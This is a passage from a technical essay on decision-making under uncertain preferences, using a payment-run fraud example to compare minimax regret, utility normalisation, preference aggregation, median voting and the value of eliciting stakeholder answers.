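Fixing the scale by convention does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. On this scale, a certain delay is worth 0.9 to cautious stakeholders and 0.5 to those with even preferences, while releasing is worth 1 − p to both. The threshold is 0.50, because the worst case for a hold is now a stakeholder who dislikes delay. The convention also changes the minimax regret threshold from 1/6 to 0.30, because the stakes are now equal under both hypotheses.

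According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), a common objection to the worst-case payoff rule is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. If we subtracted 100 from every utility under the even hypothesis, nobody's preferences would change, but the overseer would then ignore the cautious hypothesis.

Researchers in the field worry more about excessive caution. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) describes minimax regret as an alternative that others have used to reduce this caution. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, keep the worst-case rule but limit how far the worst case can be from a central estimate. They use questions about lotteries to narrow the set of possible utility functions, choose a central one from those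 that remain, and set the allowed deviation in each direction with adjustable weights.

In a simple version for the payment run, H is 1, the central estimate of B is 5, and the overseer allows B to vary over some share of the distance to 1 and 9:

| Share of the distance allowed | t when comparing losses | t when comparing gains over releasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Half | 0.125 | 0.25 |
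| All | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A smaller share brings the two thresholds closer together, so the choice of zero matters less. But the overseer has to choose the share, and at p = 0.20 that choice can decide the case. When comparing gains, a share of half the distance leads to a release, while any share below a quarter leads to a hold.

Chen and colleagues reduce caution by shrinking the set of possible utility functions. Their method finds the sum of money whose utility is least certain and asks the person to choose between that sum and a lottery, with odds set so that either answer halves the uncertainty about the sum's utility. They prove that the set eventually narrows to the true utility function if that function stays the same throughout and meets some conditions on its shape. They know of no such proof for earlier methods, including the one Zhang and colleagues use.

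This resembles the method that wasted questions on unavailable cars, and it may require more questions than necessary for a single decision. But an accurate utility function can also be used for later decisions.

The newest work relaxes the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, study how much capital to hold against a financial loss when preferences follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. Their method therefore has to estimate the distortions as well as the values, and it sets the capital for the worst combination consistent with people's answers. An overseer would face a similar difficulty with a stakeholder who exaggerates small chances of fraud, because a low stated threshold could reflect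 the exaggeration instead of a high B.

### Options that nobody would take

The best-known logical objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the overseer would never choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the expected utilities are as follows:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Largest regret, two options | Largest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
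| Wait | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third option | −5 | 5 | not available | 8 |

With two options, the overseer should intervene. Adding the third option raises the best result under hypothesis 2 from 2 to 5, so the largest regret from intervening rises to 5 and the overseer should wait. The third option reverses the decision even though it has by far the largest regret and is not a serious candidate.

The same could happen with the payment run. At p = 0.20, suppose the company could also send next week's payments early, without checks. Doing so would be 0.6 better than releasing today's run alone if the stakeholders have even preferences, and 5 worse if they are cautious. The largest regret from holding rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and the largest regret from releasing stays at 1.0. The overseer should now release the run, even though nobody intends to send the payments early.

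Averaging and worst-case utility avoid this problem, because the value they give to an action doesn't depend on the other options. But worst-case utility depends on where the overseer sets the zero of each utility scale, which doesn't affect regret. An overseer who wants a worst-case rule must therefore accept some arbitrariness, either from the set of options or from the choice of zero.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the change is reasonable. Once the third option is available, an overseer who intervenes might end up 5 below the best available result, and the guarantee should reflect this. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, rejects the demand for consistency behind the objection. In this account, the decision-maker only wants to make a reasonable choice from the actual set of options and does not care about consistency across hypothetical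 sets.

This reply is fair for someone making a single decision from a fixed list. It is less convincing for an overseer who answers to others, because anyone who can add options to the list can influence the result, even with options the overseer would not accept. A partial remedy is to agree on the list before calculating any regrets and to leave out actions the overseer has no authority to take.

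With more than two actions, minimax regret can also give a different answer from equal-weight averaging. In the earlier example, intervening was worth 10 or 0, waiting was worth 0 or 10, and slowing the process down was worth 4 under both hypotheses. The largest regret is 10 for intervening, 10 for waiting and 6 for slowing down. Under minimax regret, the overseer should therefore slow the process down, although that is not the best action at any weighting of the hypotheses. Tossing a coin between intervening and waiting, if allowed, is better still, with a largest expected regret of 5. Neither problem arises when the only options are to hold or release the run.

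### Averaging regret instead of taking the largest

Measuring outcomes by regret does not by itself lead to different decisions from expected utility. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) show this for medical treatment in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*. They define regret as the utility of the action that turns out to have been best once the diagnosis is known, minus the utility of the action taken. Regret is B for failing to treat a sick patient, H for treating a healthy patient, and zero for a correct decision.

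If the probability of disease is p, treating nobody has an expected regret of pB and treating everybody has an expected regret of (1 − p)H. Dividing both by B and replacing H/B with t/(1 − t), the difference is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This equals the net benefit of treating everybody in ordinary decision curve analysis, which plots the net benefit of different strategies against the threshold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues derive the same equality for a strategy that treats only patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold.

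The action with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected utility. An action's expected regret is the expected utility of the best possible action minus the expected utility of the action taken, and the first term is the same for every action. In the payment run under the cautious hypothesis, at p = 0.20, releasing has an expected regret of 1.8 and holding has an expected regret of 0.8. The difference of 1.0 equals the gain from holding under the ordinary formula.

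The same cancellation occurs when the overseer averages over preferences. With equal weights and p = 0.20, the average regret is 0.5 for releasing and 0.3 for holding, and the difference of 0.2 is again the average gain from holding. Minimax regret is therefore distinctive only because the overseer uses the largest regret instead of the average.

The decision also depends on which uncertainties the worst case covers. The payment-run calculations first averaged over fraud and no fraud, using p, and then took the worst case over preferences. An overseer who took the worst case over both would compare a regret of 9 for releasing a fraudulent run with a regret of 1 for a needless hold. That overseer would hold every run with any chance of fraud, so would have no use for a forecast.

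Tsalatsanis and colleagues also use regret to work out doctors' thresholds. A doctor rates how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and giving an unnecessary one, each on a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most they could feel). If the ratings are 60 and 30, the doctor considers the missed treatment twice as bad, so the threshold is 30/(30 + 60), or 33%.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary doctors deciding on biopsies for prostate cancer. One gives ratings of 50 and 10, for a threshold of about 17%, and the other gives 70 and 60, for a threshold of 46%. In the data for this example, using a statistical model to decide was best at thresholds from 8% to about 42%, and biopsying nobody was best above that. The first doctor should therefore use the model, and would biopsy a patient with a 20% risk of cancer, while the second should not biopsy anyone.

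The method also measures acceptable regret, the loss a doctor could live with if the decision proved wrong. The first doctor would tolerate missing one cancer among 20 patients who needed a biopsy, so they could withhold a biopsy without undue regret when the risk is below 5%. If two strategies differ in expected regret by less than the acceptable amount, Tsalatsanis and colleagues treat them as equivalent, and the doctor can choose the simpler one.

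Two quick ratings are much easier to collect than answers to 80 gambles, but they are imprecise when the threshold is low. If a doctor gives a missed cancer the maximum of 100, the threshold is 9% when a needless biopsy gets 10 and under 5% when it gets 5. Few people can distinguish their feelings that finely. The ratings also describe the regret of the doctor, who may dread a missed cancer partly because of a possible lawsuit, even though it is the patient who undergoes the biopsy. An overseer who used the scales for the payment run would need to ask the owners and suppliers for their ratings.

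## Whether different people's stakes can be put on one scale

The running example sets H to 1 under both hypotheses, so it measures everyone's gains and losses in days of delay. Nobody's preferences would change if the overseer used a different unit. Setting the stakes, B + H, to 1 gives cautious stakeholders a B of 0.9 and an H of 0.1, and gives stakeholders with even preferences 0.5 for each. Setting B to 1 gives cautious stakeholders an H of 1/9 and the others an H of 1. The cautious threshold is 0.10 and the even threshold 0.50 in every unit, but most of the methods for combining them give different answers:

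| Method | H = 1 | B + H = 1 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with equal weights | 0.167 | 0.30 | 0.357 |
| Minimax regret | 0.167 | 0.30 | 0.357 |
| Averaging, with 0.2 to 0.8 on the cautious hypothesis | 0.119–0.278 | 0.18–0.42 | 0.224–0.451 |
| Gamma-minimax, same range of weights | 0.119 | 0.339 | 0.451 |
| Undecided band | 0.10–0.50 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.10–0.50 |

The Gamma-minimax calculation uses a loss of zero for a correct decision, B for a released fraud, and H for a needless hold. If the zero were instead set at a clean run sent on time, the figure for B + H = 1 would be 0.42 and the other two figures would stay the same.

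At p = 0.20, an overseer who averages with equal weights or uses minimax regret should hold the run if H is the unit and release it if either of the others is. The choice of unit also changes the robust Bayesian results. With H as the unit, holding at p = 0.35 was right for every weight between 0.2 and 0.8, but with either of the other units, whether holding is right depends on the weight. With B as the unit, releasing the run at p = 0.20 becomes the robust choice.

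The undecided band does not change, because it depends only on whether holding produces a gain or a loss under each hypothesis. The other methods compare the size of a gain under one hypothesis with the size of a loss under another.

### How the unit acts like a probability

Suppose a day's delay costs a cautious stakeholder k times as much as it costs a stakeholder with even preferences. With equal weights, the mean of H is (k + 1)/2 and the mean of B is (9k + 1)/2, so the averaged threshold is

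t = (k + 1) / (10k + 2).

Setting H to 1 for everyone makes k equal to 1, setting B + H to 1 makes it 0.2, and setting B to 1 makes it 1/9. The threshold approaches 0.50 as k shrinks and 0.10 as k grows, so a suitable choice of unit can produce any threshold inside the undecided band.

Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weights. For example, equal weights with B as the unit give a threshold of 0.357, the same as a 10% weight on the cautious hypothesis with H as the unit. So an overseer who knew that exactly half of companies are cautious would still not know which threshold to use.

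Boutilier (2003) uses the foundational axioms of decision theory to examine when expected expected utility leads to sensible decisions. The axioms don't fix the unit in which each person's utility is measured, so an average of utilities is meaningful only if something other than each person's own preferences sets the relative size of the units. Boutilier calls this a need for "calibration assumptions" in a footnote to the 2002 paper on elicitation, and suggests that worried readers think of utility as expected monetary value "or some other surrogate".

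Minimising average regret leads to the same decision as averaging, so it depends on the unit in the same way. Hines (2011) also proves this equivalence in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*.

### The two-envelopes problem

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2. The average is 1.25x, so it seems you should swap, but after swapping you could use the same argument to swap back. The mistake is to treat x as a fixed amount, when it is the smaller sum in one case and the larger in the other.

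Tomasik applies the puzzle to ethics in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering). Suppose you can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. You think there is a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their number of neurons, which would make an elephant worth a quarter of a human. If a human counts as 1, the two elephants are worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If the two elephants together count as 1, the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

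The payment run has the same structure. If the unit is days of delay, stopping a fraud is worth either 9 days or 1, an average of 5, which gives a threshold of 0.167. If the unit is frauds stopped, a day's delay is equivalent to either 1/9 of a fraud or one fraud, an average of 0.56. Stopping a fraud is then worth only 1.8 days of delay, which gives a threshold of 0.357.

Tomasik argues that the puzzle can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose you value only pleasure, measured by the activity of certain neurons, and a human's pleasure is worth 1, while that of two elephants is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2. Creating the elephants is then better by 0.25, whichever option you started with. But when the uncertainty is between two sets of values, either set can be multiplied by 1,000 without changing what it recommends. Doing this to the view that favours the human gives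 the human an expected value of 500.5 and the elephants 251. Tomasik sees no correct multiplier, and prefers to let the competing views bargain over resources, like factions in a parliament. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, a reply to the essay, describes the difficulty as the lack of a common unit, since each theory's numbers have meaning only within that theory.

How far this applies to the payment run depends on what the overseer is unsure about. If the hypotheses differ because the overseer doesn't know whether the company has insurance, the uncertainty is factual. The overseer can then judge both cases by one standard, such as hardship to the suppliers, and k has a correct value. Under the even hypothesis, suppliers live from week to week, so a delay probably hurts them more than it hurts cautious stakeholders. If it hurts them twice as much, k is 0.5 and the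 threshold is 0.214, so the overseer should release the run at p = 0.20. But if the hypotheses describe people who would suffer the same hardship and care about it differently, finding out whether the company has insurance will not reveal k.

### Reference outcomes and ranges

One way to fix the scale is to find two outcomes whose difference matters equally to everyone. A single shared outcome fixes only the zero. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which groups people with similar utilities, requires all utility functions to have the same zero and scale before it compares them, and assumes that those in its database already do.

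When H is the unit, the two reference outcomes are a clean run sent on time and the same run sent a day late. This choice is reasonable if the delay affects everyone alike, for example if each stakeholder loses a day's interest on a similar sum.

An alternative, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) describe as customary, is to give each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. This is harmless for one person, but an overseer who uses it to average over several people or hypotheses assumes that the distance from best to worst matters equally under all of them. In the payment run that distance is B + H, so the averaged threshold is 0.30.

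Economists call this range normalisation the zero-one rule, and Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* reports two objections. Amartya Sen pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making all the options' utilities add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum.

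The range also depends on which outcomes the overseer lists. Suppose the overseer adds a week's delay, which would not happen today under either action. Stakeholders with even preferences, whose businesses might fail, value it at −20, and cautious ones value it at −7. The range for even preferences grows from 2 to 20 while the cautious range stays at 10, so the averaged threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.136. This reverses the decision at p = 0.20, even though the added outcome cannot occur. Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody would take can also reverse a decision.

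Even the choice between two standard ways of scaling preference weights can change a decision. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* represents a person's preferences as a list of weights, scaled so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The paper treats the two methods as equivalent, which is correct for one person because the ratios between the weights stay the same. But if we apply them to B and H and then average over the two hypotheses, the first gives a threshold of 0.30 and the second gives 0.325. A run with p = 0.31 would be held under the first and released under the second.

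### Giving every view an equal say

*Statistical normalization methods* argues for equalising the variance instead of the range. Variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the two extremes. The aim is to give each person or theory an "equal say". The paper formalises this idea in two ways and derives variance normalisation from each, using further assumptions it describes as reasonable.

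An overseer could equalise the variance separately within each decision, but with only two options this turns averaging into a weighted vote. The difference between holding and releasing becomes the same size under every hypothesis, so only its direction and the hypothesis's weight affect the result. At p = 0.49, a cautious stakeholder's gain of 3.90 would count the same as an even stakeholder's loss of 0.02 if the two hypotheses had equal weight.

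The paper proves that every method of this kind can also produce cycles. For example, suppose three equally likely hypotheses rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three hypotheses rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. An overseer who compared two options at a time and normalised within each decision would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so would never settle on one.

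The paper therefore recommends equalising the expected variance across all the decisions someone might face. This avoids the cycles but makes the scale depend on what those decisions are. Suppose the overseer considers every chance of fraud between 0 and 1 equally likely. The gain from holding is (B + H)(p − t), so the expected variance is proportional to (B + H)² times the average of (p − t)². Equalising it makes k about 0.12 and gives a threshold of 0.352. If the range is instead 0 to 0.20, k is 1.4 and the threshold is 0.15.

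| Expected range of p | Average (p − t)², cautious | Average (p − t)², even | k | Averaged threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.243 | 0.083 | 0.12 | 0.352 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

The stakeholders want the same things in both cases. When most runs are fairly safe, cautious stakeholders have little at stake in a typical decision, because p is usually close to their own threshold. The normalisation compensates by giving each unit of their utility more weight. This may be a fair way to share influence among groups over many decisions, but it is a poor estimate of how much a delay or a fraud matters to someone, because a change in the overseer's workload doesn't change how much a fraud would hurt them.

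*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by someone who worked on these methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, reaches a different verdict. It calls range normalisation the "dumbest" method but finds it has the best formal properties. Listing the same option twice can change the variance but not the range. Splitting a situation into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can also change the variance. The essay concedes that the project found no method clearly better than the others in every way.

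### Money and the overseer's own concern

Money is the most familiar common unit. Suppose the owners would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's delay and $9,000 to stop a fraud, while the suppliers would pay $100 to do either. These ratios match the cautious and even hypotheses, but k is now 10, and the averaged threshold is 0.108.

People's willingness to pay also depends on how much money they have. If a dollar matters 20 times as much to a supplier as to an owner, k falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.214. Using money without this correction treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which gives richer stakeholders more influence.

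A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes fixing the value of one dollar across moral theories, but recognises that a theory in which dollars hardly matter would then get an enormous weight, because everything else that matters in it would be worth a great many dollars. The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns. This makes the problem less likely, but somebody still has to choose the basket.

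Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, has decision-makers ask how much they would desire an option if a given moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers are comparable because they are all one person's desires. This is attractive for someone deciding about their own life. But an overseer who used it for the payment run would be measuring how much the overseer cares about the owners and suppliers, who could reasonably object to that.

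MacAskill and Ord limit their defence of averaging to cases where the competing views are already comparable, so they do not claim that it works without a scale. But the overseer may not need to know k exactly. At p = 0.20, holding gains k × 1.0 under the cautious hypothesis and loses 0.6 under the even one, so with equal weights the overseer should hold if k is above 0.6. The required value changes quickly across the band:

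| p | Hold if k is above |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.03 |

Someone could object to a hold at p = 0.45 only if they thought a day's delay matters over 30 times as much to stakeholders with even preferences. Most people could agree on that case without agreeing on a scale, but at p = 0.20 sensible people might well disagree about whether k is above or below 0.6.

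### Adding up the preferences of many people

So far the hypotheses have mostly been guesses about what stakeholders want. Even if the overseer knows that the owners are cautious and the suppliers have even preferences, the problem of scale remains, because the overseer still has to weigh one group's losses against the other's.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the classic argument for adding up utilities. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society respects unanimous preferences. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, for instance, society must be as well. Society's evaluation of a lottery can then depend only on the list of expected utilities it gives to each person. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions, and society's utility must mix in those proportions too.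 The only functions that behave this way are weighted sums, apart from a constant. The threshold for the group is therefore

t = Σ λᵢHᵢ / Σ λᵢ(Hᵢ + Bᵢ),

where λᵢ is the weight on person i. This has the same form as the stakes-weighted average for a single uncertain person, with weights on people in place of probabilities.

Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10 and divide their weight by 10, society's preferences stay the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen a unit for each person. With one owner and one supplier weighted equally, the three units again give 0.167, 0.30 and 0.357. The theorem is a good reason to add up utilities once some other method has put them on a common scale.

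Adding up people's stakes also becomes difficult when they disagree about the facts. Suppose a cautious owner puts the chance of fraud at 0.05 and a supplier with even preferences puts it at 0.45. Each estimate is below that person's threshold, so both want to release the run. An overseer who averages their beliefs gets a 0.25 chance of fraud, and averaging their values with H as the unit gives a threshold of 0.167. Since 0.25 is above that threshold, the overseer would hold a run that both of them wanted to release.

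*Representation and Aggregation of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2008) reports that several earlier papers showed that no general method avoids such conflicts when people have different beliefs. Itzhak Gilboa and coauthors responded by requiring society to respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities or on the values. Society's beliefs can then be a weighted combination of individual beliefs, and its utilities a weighted combination of individual utilities. In the example, the owner and the supplier agree on the action but disagree on both the probabilities and the values, so the overseer has less reason to defer to them.

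Gajdos and colleagues show that this solution fails for people whose beliefs are imprecise and who judge each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities, even if everyone has the same set. Their example amounts to giving a prize to one of two people, each of whom values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. Consider a bet that gives the prize to one person if some event happens and to the other if it doesn't, where neither can say anything about the event's probability. Each person's worst case is getting nothing, so each values the bet at 0, and a weighted sum of their values is also 0.

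But if society gives the two people equal weight, it values a prize for either of them at 1/2. The bet is certain to give one of them the prize, so society must value the bet at 1/2 or more even in the worst case. The two evaluations conflict. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, in general, a weighted sum can include such a person only by giving them no weight or by giving everyone else none. The result depends on applying the same kind of rationality to society as to individuals, and they suggest that relaxing this requirement could allow ways of combining preferences other than a weighted sum.

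Gaps in people's values are easier to handle because Danan and colleagues' result still allows a weighted sum. The overseer of the payment run can avoid much of the trouble over beliefs by using a single calibrated forecast for p and asking stakeholders only about B and H. This requires stakeholders to accept the forecast, which some may not do.

### The median threshold

An overseer who needs only a single threshold for everyone can choose it without a common scale if the overseer's forecasts are calibrated.

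Suppose the overseer holds every run with p above a shared threshold s, and person i would prefer the threshold tᵢ. They disagree only about runs with forecasts between s and tᵢ. Because the forecasts are calibrated, each wrong decision on such a run costs the person an average of Sᵢ|p − tᵢ|, where Sᵢ is the person's stakes. The person's expected loss from sharing a threshold is therefore

Lᵢ(s) = Sᵢ ∫ |p − tᵢ| f(p) dp,

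where the integral covers the forecasts between s and tᵢ, and f(p) describes how common each forecast is. Moving s away from tᵢ in either direction adds more runs and so can only increase the loss. If all forecasts are equally common, the loss is Sᵢ(s − tᵢ)²/2. A cautious stakeholder then loses 0.05 per run at a shared threshold of 0.20, 0.20 at 0.30 and 0.80 at 0.50.

A person's stakes multiply the whole expression for their loss, so the stakes affect how much the person loses but not which of two thresholds the person prefers. The overseer can therefore put thresholds to a vote without knowing anyone's stakes.

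Suppose five stakeholders prefer thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The median, 0.20, beats every other threshold in a majority vote. The three people who prefer 0.20 or less vote against any higher threshold, such as 0.30, because it is further from what they want. The three who prefer 0.20 or more vote against any lower one, such as 0.15, for the same reason. Duncan Black established the general result in 1948 for choices along a line where each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

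The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If the person who prefers 0.50 claims to want 0.99, the median stays at 0.20, while the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.35. That person could move the median only by claiming to want less than 0.20, which would lower it and make them worse off.

Averaging utilities is open to the same kind of manipulation. With H as the unit, the five stakeholders have a mean B of 6.9, which gives a threshold of 0.127. The person who prefers a threshold of 0.10 can get it by claiming a B of 19.5 instead of 9. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no acceptable way of normalising and adding utilities is immune to lying in general. The median avoids this because the overseer asks only for a position on a line and adds nothing up.

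In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the rules with this advantage. Each takes the median of the stakeholders' answers and any fixed votes the organiser adds. For example, an overseer who thinks missed frauds deserve extra caution could add two fixed votes at 0 to the five thresholds above. The median of the seven is 0.10, and still nobody gains by lying. The overseer has to set these votes before seeing the answers, and needs a reason for them that the stakeholders can accept.

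If the forecasts are miscalibrated but a higher forecast always means a higher true risk, the overseer can correct the cut-off afterwards. For example, if the median cut-off is 0.20 and runs with a forecast of 0.12 contain fraud 20% of the time, the overseer should hold runs with forecasts above 0.12. If higher forecasts sometimes mean lower risk, a person may have more than one favourite cut-off, and the voting argument no longer applies.

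With an even number of people, there may be two middle thresholds, and any threshold between them ties. With one owner and one supplier, the whole undecided band from 0.10 to 0.50 ties, so the method doesn't help in the case where averaging depends most on the unit.

### What a vote leaves out

The median doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose two of five stakeholders are cautious and three have even preferences, so the median threshold is 0.50. At p = 0.45 the overseer releases the run, which leaves each of the three better off by 0.1 and each of the two worse off by 3.5. If a day's delay matters about equally to all of them, the group loses 7.0 and gains 0.3. Averaging with H as the unit would set the threshold at 0.19.

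The same fault arises if the overseer weights hypotheses about a single person by their probability and takes the median. With only two hypotheses, the median is always the more probable one, so the result is the same as acting on the likeliest hypothesis.

Ignoring the intensity of preferences can leave everyone worse off. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods which avoid comparing value across moral theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. Majority voting has a similar problem when different decisions affect people differently. Suppose an overseer asks three suppliers to vote on three separate holds. Each hold makes one supplier worse off by 3 and the other two better off by 1 each, with a different supplier losing each time. All three holds pass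 by two votes to one, and every supplier ends up 1 worse off than with no holds. Each supplier is worse off on their own scale, so this result doesn't depend on comparing losses between suppliers.

The voting argument also requires options that lie along a single line, which is impossible when an overseer must decide which payments to hold, for how long and who should review them. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, study voting rules that use each person's ranking of the options. One is the Borda count, which gives the lowest-ranked of m options 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to m − 1 for the favourite. When some rankings are incomplete, Lu and Boutilier choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, measured in points. No one has to state a utility, but the Borda count treats each step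 in a ranking as equally large for every voter, so it too imposes a common scale.

An overseer who uses the median can still protect people with unusually high stakes, for example by holding any run that might bankrupt a supplier, whatever the vote. Deciding whose stakes are high enough requires comparing different people's losses, but only roughly. Many stakeholders who could not agree on a value of k would accept that a bankruptcy is worse than a late payment.

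## Whether to decide now or ask first

An overseer who averages over preferences and must decide at once needs only the means of B and H. If there is time to ask the stakeholders first, the rest of the distribution matters too, because an overseer who is already sure of B would learn nothing from the answer.

Let D be the gain from holding the run under a given preference hypothesis:

D = pB − (1 − p)H.

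An overseer who decides now holds the run if the mean of D is positive and otherwise releases it. Compared with releasing every run, this is worth max(E[D], 0). An overseer who first learns which hypothesis is true holds the run only if D itself is positive, which is worth E[max(D, 0)] on average. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(D, 0)] − max(E[D], 0).

At p = 0.20, D is 1.0 under the cautious hypothesis and −0.6 under the even one. With equal weights, an overseer who decides now holds and gains 0.2 on average. An overseer who asks first gains 1.0 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.3, which is also the average regret from holding without asking.

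The value depends on how the possible values of B are spread around their mean. Each of these beliefs has a mean B of 5 with H = 1, so each gives a threshold of 1/6:

| Belief about B | Value of asking at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|
| Certainly 5 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9 | 0.11 |
| Equally likely to be 1 or 9 | 0.30 |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 50 | 0.72 |

In the last case, an overseer who doesn't ask will hold the run because of a one-in-ten possibility, and nine times out of ten the stakeholders will gain nothing from the hold. Greater uncertainty about preferences can therefore be a good reason to ask.

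### Release, ask or hold

Suppose that asking takes time and so causes a loss of 0.1, about the same as a delay of two and a half hours. Within the undecided band, with equal weights, an answer is worth 5p − 0.5 when p is below 1/6 and 0.5 − p when p is above it. The overseer should therefore release the run if p is below 0.12, ask if it is between 0.12 and 0.40, and hold the run without asking if it is above 0.40. Pauker and Kassirer's rule for medical tests has the same three zones, but the uncertainty there is about whether the patient is ill rather than what the stakeholders want.

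For a question that costs c, the overseer should ask when p is between 0.10 + c/5 and 0.50 − c. This range disappears when c reaches 1/3, and the overseer then uses the averaged threshold of 1/6. As c falls to zero, the range widens to the whole undecided band, from 0.10 to 0.50.

For any nonzero weights on the two hypotheses, a free and reliable answer is worth something exactly when the hypotheses disagree about what to do. Proponents of imprecise probability call these cases undecided, while Bayesians say the overseer should ask. When asking takes little time or effort, both can recommend it.

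This narrows their dispute considerably. Believers in imprecision are right that cases in the band are special and that an average hides something important about them. But a Bayesian with a single set of weights can see this too, because the spread of preferences affects the value of asking. The two sides still disagree about what to do when asking is difficult or impossible. A Bayesian can then say which undecided cases deserve a question, but only by using weights and a common scale that the other side may reject.

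The exact weights often matter less for deciding whether to ask than for deciding whether to hold. At p = 0.20, an answer is worth the smaller of w and 0.6(1 − w), where w is the weight on the cautious hypothesis. If w is between 0.2 and 0.8, the answer is worth at least 0.12. An overseer who knows only that w is in this range cannot say whether to hold or release the run, but can be confident that asking is worthwhile even if it lowers the expected value by 0.1.

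Iskandar's *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies such ranges in general. The lowest value always occurs at an extreme of the set of probabilities, here at w = 0.8. The highest can occur in the interior, as it does here at w = 0.375, where the answer is worth 0.375. Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of an answer to someone who follows a particular rule for imprecise probabilities. That value can lie outside the range. For instance, an answer lowers the largest regret at p = 0.20 from 0.6 to zero, so it is worth 0.6 to an overseer who follows minimax regret. That is more than it would be worth to an averaging overseer with any weights.

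### When free evidence seems harmful

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with precise probabilities never lowers their expected utility by looking at free evidence before deciding. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that this result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible decision theories for them. Grünwald and Halpern also argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone who uses a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

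One cause is dilation, in which new evidence widens a set of probabilities. Suppose the overseer knows that exactly half of companies are cautious, so holding at p = 0.20 gains 0.2 on average. A clerk relays the company's answer but may reverse it, and the overseer has no idea how often this happens. A reported "hold" means the company is certainly cautious if the clerk never reverses answers, and certainly not cautious if the clerk always does. The overseer's probability that the company is cautious could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true after a reported "release", so either report turns a clear case into an undecided one.

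As with the survey of suppliers, the overseer can avoid the harm by choosing a plan in advance, such as holding the run whatever the clerk reports. Iskandar defines the value of information by comparing advance plans that may depend on the answer with those that ignore it, so the value cannot be negative. The problem also disappears if the answer is fully reliable, because it leaves only one hypothesis. Believers in imprecision therefore have no reason to avoid clear answers about preferences.

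### Wrong answers

Stakeholders may misread a question, answer carelessly or misjudge what they want. Suppose they give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever hypothesis is true, and the overseer does as they say. At p = 0.20, the average gain is

0.5 × (1 − e) × 1.0 − 0.5 × e × 0.6 = 0.5 − 0.8e.

Subtracting the 0.2 from deciding now leaves 0.3 − 0.8e as the value of asking, where e is the share of answers that are wrong. This value falls to zero at an error rate of 37.5%, well below the 50% at which answers are pure chance. Above 37.5%, the overseer should hold the run whatever the stakeholders say, so there is no point in asking. If asking itself lowers the payoff by 0.1, it stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 25%.

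Errors also shrink the range of p where asking is best:

| Error rate | Ask if the question is free | Ask if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10–0.50 | 0.12–0.40 |
| 10% | 0.11–0.36 | 0.13–0.29 |
| 20% | 0.12–0.28 | 0.14–0.22 |

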